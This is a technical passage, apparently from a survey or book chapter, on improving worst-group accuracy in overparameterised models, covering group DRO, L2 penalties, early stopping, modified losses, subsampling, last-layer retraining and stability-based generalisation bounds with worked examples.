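Here $p$ is the number of random features, and $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde\mu^2$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function. The theorem requires that $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, that $p$ grows faster than $n\ln^4n$, that the inputs have well-behaved tails, and that the activation is odd and non-linear with a non-zero linear part. With $d=400$, $n=2{,}000$ and the tanh activation, $\tilde\lambda$ is about 0.05 at $\lambda=0$. Making the model larger removes only the second term, so the reliance on misleading features remains at any width.

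Tuning for average accuracy does not solve the problem either. If the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there are enough examples per dimension, reliance on the misleading features is positive and still rising at the penalty that minimises average test loss. These features help on new data with the same correlations but hurt the groups in which the correlations fail.

Gaps in test error between groups can also persist without a misleading feature. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives each group's test error for ridge regression on random projections of the inputs, as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and parameters grow in proportion. It compares the gap under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. An overparameterised shared model can widen the gap when there are more input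 dimensions than examples, even if the groups are the same size. In some settings the gap remains however many parameters the model has.

### Networks that learn their own features

The random-features models have fixed hidden features, and training only adjusts the weights that combine them. Real networks also learn the features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that learns its features. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs are equal (the XOR function), so neither input alone helps predict it. A third, misleading input is correlated with the label and predicts it linearly.

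Earlier work showed that such a network can learn XOR in $d$ dimensions from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The 2026 paper proves that this many examples are not enough when the misleading input is present, and works out the errors of the majority and minority groups separately.

This result uses online training, with new examples in every batch, so the network never has to memorise an exception. The network relies on the misleading input because that input is easier to learn, not because using it leads to a perfect fit with a smaller norm. Sagawa and colleagues raised a related possibility in 2020, that the correct rule might be accurate but too complex for training to favour. The theorems about smallest norms and largest margins do not cover this case, since they take the features as given and describe only where training ends.

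## Making group weights matter again

Group weights lose their effect in a linear model trained to a perfect fit with squared or logistic loss. A developer can restore the effect by preventing the perfect fit, changing the loss, or changing the data and the number of trainable parameters. Each approach has helped the worst-off group in some experiments, but proofs of this benefit cover only linear models.

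### Penalising large parameters

An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac\mu2\|\theta\|^2$ to the training objective. In a linear model with squared loss, this raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by $\mu$. The flat directions disappear, the objective becomes strongly convex, and each choice of group weights has exactly one minimiser. Zhai and colleagues write it out. If training starts at zero, the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $Q$ is the diagonal matrix of example weights, the minimiser is

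$$\theta=(X^\top QX+\mu I)^{-1}X^\top Qy .$$

The weights in $Q$ now affect the result. In the three-parameter version of the two-person example, every choice of $q$ led from zero to $(1,-2,0)$. With $\mu=0.1$, the solution depends on $q$. The last column gives the loss on new members of group B, who have input $(1,0,0)$ and label $-1$.

| Weight $q$ on A | $\theta$ | Training loss of A | Training loss of B | Loss on new members of B |
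|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.810, −0.905, 0) | 0.018 | 0.409 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | (0.610, −1.341, 0) | 0.076 | 0.036 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | (0.034, −0.931, 0) | 0.466 | 0.005 | 0.53 |

Without the penalty, the loss on new members of B was 2. With it, a weight of 0.1 on A brings the worst-group loss on new data close to its best possible value of 0.5. But group DRO would set $q=0.6$, which equalises the training losses at 0.056 and gives new members of B a loss of 1.39. The penalty makes the weights matter, but choosing them by training loss still gives the wrong weights.

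A weak penalty has little effect. With $\mu=0.001$, changing $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 only moves $\theta_2$ from −1.990 to −1.977. In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the penalised model's average training loss and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. The penalised model is a combination of the training inputs, as the smallest perfect fit is, and the distance between the two is at most

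$$\sqrt{2n\varepsilon/\lambda_{\min}} .$$

For $q=0.5$ the average training loss is 0.056 and the bound is 0.77, which is also the actual distance to two decimal places.

Theorem 6 of Zhai and colleagues extends this to wide neural networks with squared loss and a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters. If the training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, the network's predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows. In their test with six MNIST images, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO still reached the same model at $\mu=0.1$, but not at $\mu=10$.

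Zhai and colleagues conclude that a useful penalty must significantly worsen training performance. This is true of the training loss, but training accuracy can stay high. The penalised group DRO model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds still classified 99.1 per cent of the training images correctly.

The corresponding theorem for logistic loss is also weaker. It guarantees agreement between the penalised network and the maximum-margin solution of its linear approximation only where that solution's output exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/(2\varepsilon))}$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to $10^{-8}$ only about halves this threshold, so the group weights may still matter near the decision boundary even when the training loss is very small.

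The penalties in the 2019 experiments were 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. With group DRO, they lowered average accuracy on new data from 97.4 to 96.6 per cent for Waterbirds and from 94.7 to 93.5 per cent for CelebA. These losses were small compared with the large gains in the worst group.

### Stopping early

Group weights affect the path training takes even when they do not affect the model it converges to. In the two-person example, one step of size $\eta$ from zero leads to $(0,-0.5\eta,0)$ with $q=0.5$ and to $(0.8\eta,-0.1\eta,0)$ with $q=0.9$. Training that stops early therefore returns a model that depends on the weights.

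For squared loss and fixed weights, stopping early resembles adding a penalty. Along a direction in which the objective has curvature $a$, gradient descent with small steps fits a share $1-e^{-at}$ of the signal by training time $t$, while a solution with penalty strength $\mu$ fits a share $a/(a+\mu)$. Both leave directions of low curvature mostly unfitted. Each group contributes to the curvature in proportion to its weight, so raising a group's weight makes training fit that group sooner.

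Suppose all inputs in a group equal one vector of length 1, at right angles to every other group's inputs. After training time 10, a group with the 1.2 per cent weight that ERM gives waterbirds on land still has 89 per cent of its initial error. With a weight of 25 per cent, it has 8 per cent of that error left. This helps to explain why early stopping was so harmful to ERM and so useful to group DRO in the 2019 experiments.

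Early stopping lowered average accuracy more than the penalty did on the image tasks. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy fell from 97.4 to 93.2 per cent on Waterbirds, from 94.7 to 91.8 on CelebA, and from 82.0 to 81.4 on MultiNLI. Early stopping is also harder to analyse, because the group losses are still changing when training stops.

### Adding a margin of safety for small groups

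Even a penalised model can have a much larger generalisation gap in a small group than in a large one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ \Big\{\hat R_i(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_i}}\Big\}.$$

The term $C/\sqrt{n_i}$ takes its form from the classical bounds, in which group $i$'s gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_i}$ for a fixed model class. If $C/\sqrt{n_i}$ bounded every group's gap from above, this objective would be an upper bound on the true worst-group risk. In practice the developer tunes $C$ on validation data, so the result carries no guarantee.

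The adjustment can correct the weights in the two-person example. Suppose group A has 10,000 identical examples and group B has one, with $\mu=0.1$ as before. At $C=0.465$, the adjusted losses are equal when $q=0.1$, so group DRO chooses that weight instead of 0.6. The loss on new members of B falls from 1.39 to 0.53.

On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent, and the average hardly changed. The best value on Waterbirds was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to the loss of the largest. At $C=4$ the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

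The adjustment can't replace the penalty. A perfect fit still minimises the adjusted objective, because no model can bring the smallest group's adjusted loss below $C/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. Other models minimise it too, since with $C=2$ the largest group could have a training loss of up to 0.23 without raising the maximum. The objective gives no reason to prefer one of these minimisers over another.

### Losses with a polynomial tail

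Another approach lets the model classify every training example correctly but changes the loss so that the weights survive. In Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, the loss depends on the margin $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$ as follows:

$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}\text{a standard loss such as a scaled logistic} & m<\beta,\\[2pt] \big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{-\alpha} & m\ge\beta,\end{cases}$$

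with $\alpha>0$ and the pieces chosen so that the whole is convex, smooth at the join and decreasing.

The tail of the loss determines whether a group weight $w$ still has an effect as the margin $m$ grows. With an exponential tail, $we^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$, so the weight shifts the margin by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to a large margin. With a polynomial tail, $w/m^\alpha=1/(w^{-1/\alpha}m)^\alpha$, so the weight rescales the margin by the same factor however large the margin becomes.

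For any linearly separable dataset, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps converges in direction to the unit-length $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_j\frac{w_j}{(y_j\,\theta\cdot x_j)^\alpha}$$

among the models that classify every example correctly. For two examples with inputs of length 1 at right angles, the ratio of their margins tends to $(w_1/w_2)^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. If one has 21 times the weight of the other and $\alpha=1$, the ratio is 2.76. With an exponential tail, the ratio tends to 1.

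The usual weights, which are inversely proportional to class size, are too small for this loss. Suppose one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, and the inputs have so many dimensions that the examples are nearly orthogonal. With $\alpha=1$, an example's margin $m$ is then proportional to $w^{1/3}$, where $w$ is its weight, and so is its contribution to the gradient, $w/m^2$. The two classes therefore contribute equally when each example in the smaller class has $\tau^3$ times the weight of one in the larger class. At an imbalance of ten to one, that is a weight of 1,000 instead of 10.

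Wang and colleagues prove that, with weights near $\tau^3$, the error on a balanced test set approaches zero in some high-dimensional settings where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at or above one eighth. The proof makes the demanding assumptions that the examples in each class cluster around that class's centre and that the number of dimensions exceeds a multiple of $n^3$. For 100 examples, $n^3$ is a million.

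They also kept training networks after they reached perfect training accuracy on two small datasets: cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 at a ratio of ten to one, and 2 per cent of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group. With the same weights, the polynomial loss beat cross-entropy in every comparison, by up to 9 percentage points on test sets with equal-sized groups or classes. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. These were the largest powers that kept training stable, and both are below the power of 3 in the theorem.

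### Larger margins for small groups

The vector-scaling loss of Kini and colleagues keeps the exponential tail but changes the model's output inside it. For an example in group $i$ with margin $m$, it is

$$\ell_i(m)=\omega_i\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,\iota_i-\Delta_i m}\big).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_i$ is an additive shift, and $\Delta_i$ is a multiplicative factor. At large margins the loss is about $\omega_ie^{\iota_i}e^{-\Delta_im}$, so a shift does the same as a weight, and both lose their influence. The factor $\Delta_i$ keeps its influence because it changes how fast the loss decays. As the limit on the parameters' length grows, the direction of the best linear model approaches that of the solution to

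$$\min_\theta\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_j\,\theta\cdot x_j\ \ge\ \frac1{\Delta_i}\ \text{ for every example } j \text{ in group } i .$$

A small group with a small $\Delta_i$ must therefore have a larger margin.

This makes memorising more expensive. The previous section had an example with 980 ordinary cases and 20 exceptions, in which the smallest-norm model relied on the misleading feature and stored the exceptions in noise coordinates. Raising the margin required for exceptions changes the best parameters, and with them the errors on new data:

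| Margin required for exceptions | Parameter on misleading feature | Parameter on core feature | Error, new exceptions | Error, new ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 61% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 29% | 7% |
| 49 | −0.10 | 7.75 | 16% | 16% |

In the last row, the margins are inversely proportional to the group sizes, and the model relies almost entirely on the core feature. The worst group's error falls from 98 to 16 per cent, while the average error rises from 2 to 16 per cent because the misleading feature was useful for the majority.

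Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, prove that in a similar model with a core and a misleading feature, the worst-group error can be made to vanish as the dimension grows, however unequal the groups are, if the total signal grows fast enough. They use an exponential version of the loss, set each $\Delta_i$ within a factor of two of the group's share of the data, and choose matching weights or shifts. With weights and shifts alone, the worst-group error can stay above a positive constant. The proof requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the misleading one, and a dimension of at least about $n^2\ln n$.

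At the start of training, when all outputs are zero, the factor $\Delta_i$ multiplies the gradient as a weight would, so a small factor slows learning on the group it should protect. Kini and colleagues counter this with the additive shifts, which they make larger for smaller groups. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 passes with factors that require a margin about 3.5 times as large for waterbirds on land as for the largest group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

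| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Additive shifts only | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Multiplicative factors only | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 78.9 |

The standard deviations are mostly around 2 points. The factors account for most of the gain, as the theory predicts, and the shifts have no clear effect at the end of training. Group DRO improved cross-entropy by 7 points even here, which suggests that its gain on Waterbirds in the 2019 standard runs was at least partly real. All these results are well below the 90.5 per cent that penalised group DRO reached with the size adjustment. But Kini and colleagues did not tune their factors, and under the rule of Behnia and colleagues the margin ratio would be about 62 instead of 3.5.

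### Discarding data from large groups

Subsampling changes the data instead of the objective. In the example with exceptions, if we keep all 20 exceptions and only 20 ordinary cases, the misleading feature is wrong half the time, so using it no longer helps the model fit the data with a smaller norm. But this leaves 40 training examples instead of 1,000. For Waterbirds, equal groups of 56 would keep only 224 of the 4,795 images.

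Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, compare subsampling with two methods that keep all the data: drawing small groups more often, and weighting their losses more heavily. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training with both of these methods but not with subsampling. This is what we would expect if the effect of weighting fades as training continues, since subsampling removes examples permanently. However, subsampling gave lower average accuracy. Cross-entropy with subsampling was also a strong baseline in Wang and colleagues' comparison of losses.

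### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can also train fewer parameters. Last-layer retraining, the approach behind deep feature reweighting, fits a new final layer on held-out data after ERM training. The network has not fitted those examples, and the last layer may be too small to fit them all, so group weights can have an effect again.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out how large the weights should be when the groups are two classes. Let $\kappa=d/n$ be the number of features per retraining example, now below 1, and let $\pi$ be the smaller class's share. For Gaussian features and squared loss, both classes have the same error when the weight on the smaller class is

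$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}\pi+\Big(\frac{1-\pi}\pi-1\Big)\frac{\kappa}{2\pi-\kappa}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. The second corrects for overfitting, because the model fits the heavily weighted examples too closely and their training errors understate the true error. With $\pi=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.2$, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. If the class means lie at a distance of 2 on either side of the origin, with noise of variance 1, their equations give these errors:

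| Method | Error, smaller class | Error, larger class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Stromberg and colleagues say that the corrected weight strongly outperforms the usual one in this setting, but the worst class gains only about 0.1 points while the larger class loses 1.4. The advantage over subsampling is much clearer, because discarding three quarters of the larger class raises $\kappa$ from 0.2 to 0.5, and the resulting noise cancels nearly all the benefit to the smaller class. Weights are therefore the better choice unless the model can fit all the training data, in which case they have no effect and subsampling is most useful.

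No weight equalises the errors if $\kappa$ exceeds $2\pi$, which happens when the smaller class has fewer than $d/2$ examples. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its last layer, so the smaller class would need more than 1,024 retraining examples for such a weight to exist. Stromberg and colleagues argue that real features have a lower effective dimension. When they retrained the last layer of a smaller network on CelebA, the best weight did increase as the number of retraining images fell.

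Hill and colleagues investigated why last-layer retraining had seemed to work even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They found little support for their first hypothesis, that the new layer approached the maximum-margin solution. The layer was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin did not predict its accuracy. Because convergence is slow, group weights and group balance can still affect the result when the last layer has more parameters than examples.

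They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 separately in each stage, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly outperformed ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of ERM trained on data with the same balance, with correlations of about 0.9 or more on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The correlation was less consistent on CelebA, where one of the five values was only 0.35. On MultiNLI, perfect balance was not the best choice.

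This explains why methods that retrain without group labels succeed. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, balances the classes and weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the original network's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.05$ counts 43 times as much as one with $\hat p=0.99$. Since the original network does worst on minority groups, these weights balance the groups indirectly.

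### Labels, average accuracy and proofs

The interventions differ most in how many group labels they need. The table gives changes in average accuracy in percentage points, relative to group DRO under standard training unless stated otherwise.

| Intervention | Examples that need group labels | Average accuracy on new data | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | All training data | −0.8 on Waterbirds, −1.2 on CelebA | Wide networks, but only a limit on the effect |
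| Early stopping | All training data | −4.2 on Waterbirds, −2.9 on CelebA, −0.6 on MultiNLI | Exact for linear models with squared loss and fixed weights |
| Size adjustment | All training data | A further −2.9 on Waterbirds, −0.1 on CelebA | Heuristic based on classical bounds |
| Polynomial tail | All training data | Higher than cross-entropy if groups count equally | Linear models |
| Vector scaling | All training data | Higher than cross-entropy if groups count equally | Linear models |
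| Subsampling | All training data | Lower than with all the data | Linear models |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | Held-out data only | Similar to ERM | Linear last layer with Gaussian features |

Last-layer retraining is the least demanding method, but it still requires minority examples that the network was not trained on. Most of Delzer and Bender's runs lacked such examples. They also note that researchers have often tuned correction methods for published evaluations on validation data with many minority examples, which makes the methods look more robust than they are in practice.

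No one has proved that any of these methods improves the worst group's accuracy in a neural network that learns its own features. For last-layer retraining, such a proof would have to show that ERM learns both the core feature and the misleading one, since a new last layer can only use features the network has already learned. Hill and colleagues note that this assumption still has no substantial theoretical justification.

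## Algorithmic stability as a replacement

Uniform convergence must hold even for models that training would never return, whereas algorithmic stability depends only on the training algorithm. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's losses, the generalisation gap is small, however large the model class is. For convex losses with a penalty, stability gives every group a guarantee that does not depend on the number of parameters. However, the guarantee is weak for small groups with large weights, and an algorithm that hardly reacts to single examples can't learn cases that appear only once.

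### Replacing one example

Let $\theta_S$ be the model that an algorithm returns for the training set $S$, and let $S^{(j)}$ be the same set with example $z_j$ replaced by a new example $z'$. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if

$$\big|\ell(\theta_S;z)-\ell(\theta_{S^{(j)}};z)\big|\le\beta$$

for every training set, every replacement and every example $z$ on which we compare the two models. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. A bound of $\beta$ for removals gives a bound of $2\beta$ for replacements.

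Two observations connect stability to the generalisation gap. Suppose $z_j$ belongs to group $i$ and $z'$ is a new draw from the same group. The model $\theta_S$ has never seen $z'$, so its expected loss on $z'$ is its expected true risk in the group. And since $z_j$ and $z'$ come from the same distribution, we can exchange their names: the expected loss of $\theta_S$ on $z_j$ equals the expected loss of $\theta_{S^{(j)}}$ on $z'$. Averaging over the examples in group $i$ gives

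$$\mathbb E\big[R_i(\theta_S)-\hat R_i(\theta_S)\big]=\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j\in i}\mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta_S;z')-\ell(\theta_{S^{(j)}};z')\big]\le\beta .$$

The stability bound does not depend on the size of the model class. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the bound for a single population, and the only additional assumption the group version needs is that group sizes are fixed.

The equality compares the loss on an example when training leaves it out with the loss when training includes it. This comparison separates the aligned group from the misled group in the earlier linear example, which two-sided uniform bounds could not do. In the aligned group, an example has a margin of 3.9 if training leaves it out and 35.9 if training includes it. The model classifies it correctly either way, so the expected gap in classification error is almost zero. In the misled group, the margin changes from −3.9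 to 28.1. The model is wrong only when training leaves the example out, so the expected gap is almost 1.

The constant $\beta$ does not reflect this distinction because it must hold for every possible $z$. If $z$ has the noise of $z_j$ with its sign reversed, training on $z_j$ turns a correct prediction for $z$ into a wrong one, so $\beta$ is 1 for both groups under classification error. With this loss, $\beta$ is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier, so stability proofs use continuous losses such as logistic loss.

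Stability also does not measure how well the model fits. An algorithm that ignores its data has $\beta=0$ but may have high risk in every group.

### A convex problem without uniform convergence

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) shows that stability can guarantee learnability where uniform convergence fails. In its example, a model is a vector $\theta$ of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions that should lie close to an unknown centre. Each training example reveals a random half of the centre's coordinates, and the loss is the distance between $\theta$ and the centre in those coordinates. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in $\theta$.

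Suppose the centre is the origin and there are $n=20$ examples and $d=2^{20}$ coordinates, about a million. The chance that all 20 examples hide a given coordinate is $2^{-20}$, so with probability about 0.63 at least one coordinate is hidden in every example. The model at distance 1 from the origin along this coordinate has zero training loss, but its true risk is ½ because new examples reveal the coordinate half the time. Uniform convergence therefore fails, with a gap of ½ between training loss and true risk, and minimising the training loss may return this model.

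A unique training minimiser can still generalise badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small strictly convex term to the loss and take infinitely many coordinates. The training minimiser is then unique, but for every sample size its true risk is at least ½, while the best model has a risk of at most 0.01.

Adding the penalty $\tfrac\mu2\|\theta\|^2$ to the training objective makes it strongly convex, and training becomes stable. Write $F$ for the objective on the original data and $F'$ for the objective after replacing one example, with minimisers $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Strong convexity means that each objective rises by at least $\tfrac\mu2\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$ between its own minimiser and the other one. Adding the two inequalities gives

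$$\mu\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\le\big[F(\theta')-F'(\theta')\big]-\big[F(\theta)-F'(\theta)\big].$$

On the right, everything cancels except the losses on the old and the new example, each with weight $1/n$. If losses are $L$-Lipschitz, each of them changes by at most $L\|\theta-\theta'\|$ between the two models. Hence $\|\theta-\theta'\|\le 2L/(\mu n)$, and no loss changes by more than $2L^2/(\mu n)$. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use strong convexity only once and get twice this constant.)

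If the best model has length at most $r$, the penalty adds at most $\mu r^2/2$ to the risk. Choosing $\mu=2L/(r\sqrt n)$ balances the two terms and gives an expected excess risk of at most $2Lr/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions. With $L=r=1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02.

The penalty is not equivalent to a limit on length. Uniform convergence fails in this example even for models of length at most 0.001, with a gap of 0.0005 that never shrinks relative to their length. No fixed limit works for all distributions either, because the limit must shrink towards zero if the centre is the origin and approach 1 if the centre is at distance 1.

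This is consistent with Cousins's result that, under classification error, learning for every distribution requires uniform convergence. That result does not apply to the convex problem, because the loss there has a different form. The guarantee for the convex problem still relies on the limits on $L$ and $r$.

### Fixed group weights

With fixed group weights, the argument needs one change. In the objective

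$$\sum_{i=1}^K q_i\hat R_i(\theta)+\frac\mu2\|\theta\|^2,$$

an example in group $i$ has weight $q_i/n_i$ instead of $1/n$. Replacing it therefore changes any loss by at most

$$\beta_i=\frac{2L^2q_i}{\mu n_i},$$

which also bounds the group's expected generalisation gap. The number of parameters is irrelevant, but the group's weight is not. With $L=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and 56 examples among 4,795, the bound depends on the weight as follows:

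| Weight on the group of 56 | Bound on its expected gap |
|---|---|
| 1.2% (ERM) | 0.004 |
| 25% (equal weights for four groups) | 0.089 |
| 100% | 0.36 |

ERM has the same stability bound on the generalisation gap for every group because it weights every example equally. A small group's examples barely affect the model, which keeps the group's gap tiny but can also leave its training loss high. Raising the weight on those examples lowers their training loss but loosens the bound.

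The penalty must also be strong. At $\mu=0.0001$, all three bounds are a thousand times larger, and even the ERM bound is about 4.

### When the worst group can change

In group DRO, the weights depend on the data. Replacing one example can change which group is worst, and the objective's gradient then jumps from one group's to another's. The cancellation in the previous proof no longer works. We can still compare the values of the objectives. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, one example in group $i$ changes the maximum by at most $B/n_i$ at any $\theta$. Each bracket in the strong-convexity inequality is then at most $B/n_i$ in size, so

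$$\|\theta-\theta'\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\mu n_i}} .$$

The bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, and a small example shows that the square root is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose a one-parameter model has an average loss of $0.5-0.03\,\theta$ in group A and $0.5+0.03\,\theta$ in group B. With $\mu=0.1$, the penalised maximum is lowest at $\theta=0$. Suppose also that replacing one of group A's 56 examples raises the group's average loss by $1/56$ at every $\theta$. Group A then becomes the worst group at $\theta=0$, and the minimiser moves to about 0.30, half the distance that the bound allows. With fixed group weights, the minimiser would not move, because adding a constant to a group's loss does not change where the weighted sum is lowest.

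The average group losses hardly change in this case, but a single example's loss can be much steeper than its group's average loss, so uniform stability has to allow for a change of 0.3.

Smoothing the maximum removes the jump. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, reward the adversary for spreading its weights:

$$\max_{q\in\Delta}\Big\{\sum_iq_i\hat R_i(\theta)-\tau\sum_iq_i\ln q_i\Big\}=\tau\ln\sum_ie^{\hat R_i(\theta)/\tau}.$$

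The best weights are proportional to $e^{\hat R_i/\tau}$, so a small change in one group's loss shifts them only slightly. The smoothed value exceeds the maximum by at most $\tau\ln K$. With $n$ examples in every group, Zhou and Bassily prove that replacing one of them moves the solution by at most

$$\frac3n\Big(\frac L\mu+\frac B{\sqrt{\mu\tau}}\Big).$$

The next table compares the resulting bounds on the change in any loss, with $L=B=1$, $\mu=\tau=0.1$ and four groups of equal size.

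| Objective | $n=56$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 0.089 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| Smoothed maximum | 1.07 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Smoothing gives an excess-risk bound that shrinks faster as the data grow. If the penalties shrink at the best speed, the bound is of order $n^{-1/3}$ for the plain maximum and $n^{-1/2}$ for the smoothed version. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a bound of 0.01 takes a million examples per group at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Because the smoothed bound has larger constants, it is better only above about 180 examples per group. Smoothing can also raise the objective by 0.14 at $\tau=0.1$.

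### From each group to the worst group

A bound on every group's expected gap does not bound the expected largest gap. Suppose each of four groups independently has a gap of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Every expected gap is zero, but the largest gap is +0.1 unless all four are negative, so its expected value is about 0.09. Even a model chosen before seeing the data, for which $\beta=0$, has this problem, because sampling noise makes the model look better on some groups than it is.

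One solution is to show that each group's gap is small with high probability, and then add up the failure probabilities. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, do this for a method with two levels. The lower level trains a linear last layer on the training data with a smoothed group DRO objective. The upper level uses held-out data to choose the strengths of the penalty and the smoothing. Their smoothing term is $-\tfrac\tau2\|q-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\|^2$, which penalises weights that differ from equal weights. If losses lie between $-M$ and $M$, the stability constant is

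$$\beta=\frac{2L^2}{\mu n_{\min}}\Big(1+\frac{M\sqrt K}\tau\Big).$$

Replacing one example changes the gap of group $i$ by at most $2\beta$, plus $2M/n_i$ if the example belongs to that group. A standard concentration inequality then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta/4$, every group satisfies

$$R_i-\hat R_i\le\beta+\sqrt{\Big(4n\beta^2+8M\beta+\frac{4M^2}{n_{\min}}\Big)\frac{\ln(4K/\delta)}2}.$$

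The first term under the square root contributes about $\sqrt n\,\beta$, where $n$ is the size of the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues' informal summary of the theorem omits the factor $\sqrt n$, which is about 69 for 4,795 examples. Holding the other groups' data fixed reduces this factor to $\sqrt{n_i}$, because only the $n_i$ examples in group $i$ are then random. For a group of 56, $\sqrt{n_i}$ is about 7.5. Zhou and Bassily avoid the factor, up to logarithms, by using a sharper inequality that Feldman and Vondrák proved in 2019.

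The theorem's assumptions suit a last layer trained on fixed features. The losses must be convex, bounded and Lipschitz in the trained weights, and the strengths $\mu$ and $\tau$ must stay above fixed positive minimums. Shen and colleagues also extend the theorem to the case where held-out data determine the rest of the network. The last layer's stability constant stays the same, but the error from choosing on held-out data grows as $\sqrt{k/n_{\text{val}}}$, where $k$ is the number of quantities chosen this way and $n_{\text{val}}$ is the number of held-out examples in the smallest group. This error therefore depends on the network's parameter count again, and with 25 million parameters and 100 such examples, the square root is 500.

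The constants are large even without the network. With $M=1$ and only the two strengths to choose, this part of the bound exceeds 0.1 unless the smallest group has more than 300,000 held-out examples.

On a version of CelebA where blond men wear glasses only in the test images, the two-level version of group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 77.0 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for ordinary group DRO. However, the two-level version tunes the rest of the network as well as the last layer, so its bound is far above 1, and the experiments provide little evidence about the bound.

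### Private training for the worst-off group

Zhou and Bassily's main aim is differential privacy, a strong form of stability. A randomised training algorithm is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-private if replacing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, plus $\delta$. Anyone who sees the model can then learn little about whether a particular person was in the data.

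Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it takes a fresh part of every group's data and minimises the smoothed maximum plus a penalty on the distance from the previous solution. It then adds Gaussian noise to the result. Stability determines how much noise is necessary, because the noise has to hide the effect of any one example. The penalty doubles from phase to phase, so later solutions are more stable and need less noise. With $n$ examples per group, the expected excess risk for the worst group is at most of order

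$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt d}{n\epsilon},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of privacy. For $\epsilon=1$ and 10,000 examples per group, it is 0.01 with 10,000 parameters and 0.5 with 25 million. Zhou and Bassily show that the rate is nearly the best possible when every group has a fixed dataset of this size.

Without privacy, the same analysis shows that solving the penalised, smoothed problem once, with suitable $\mu$ and $\tau$, achieves an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. This matches the lower bound from *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods with this rate, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, could use each example only once, whereas the stable method can make any number of passes over a fixed dataset.

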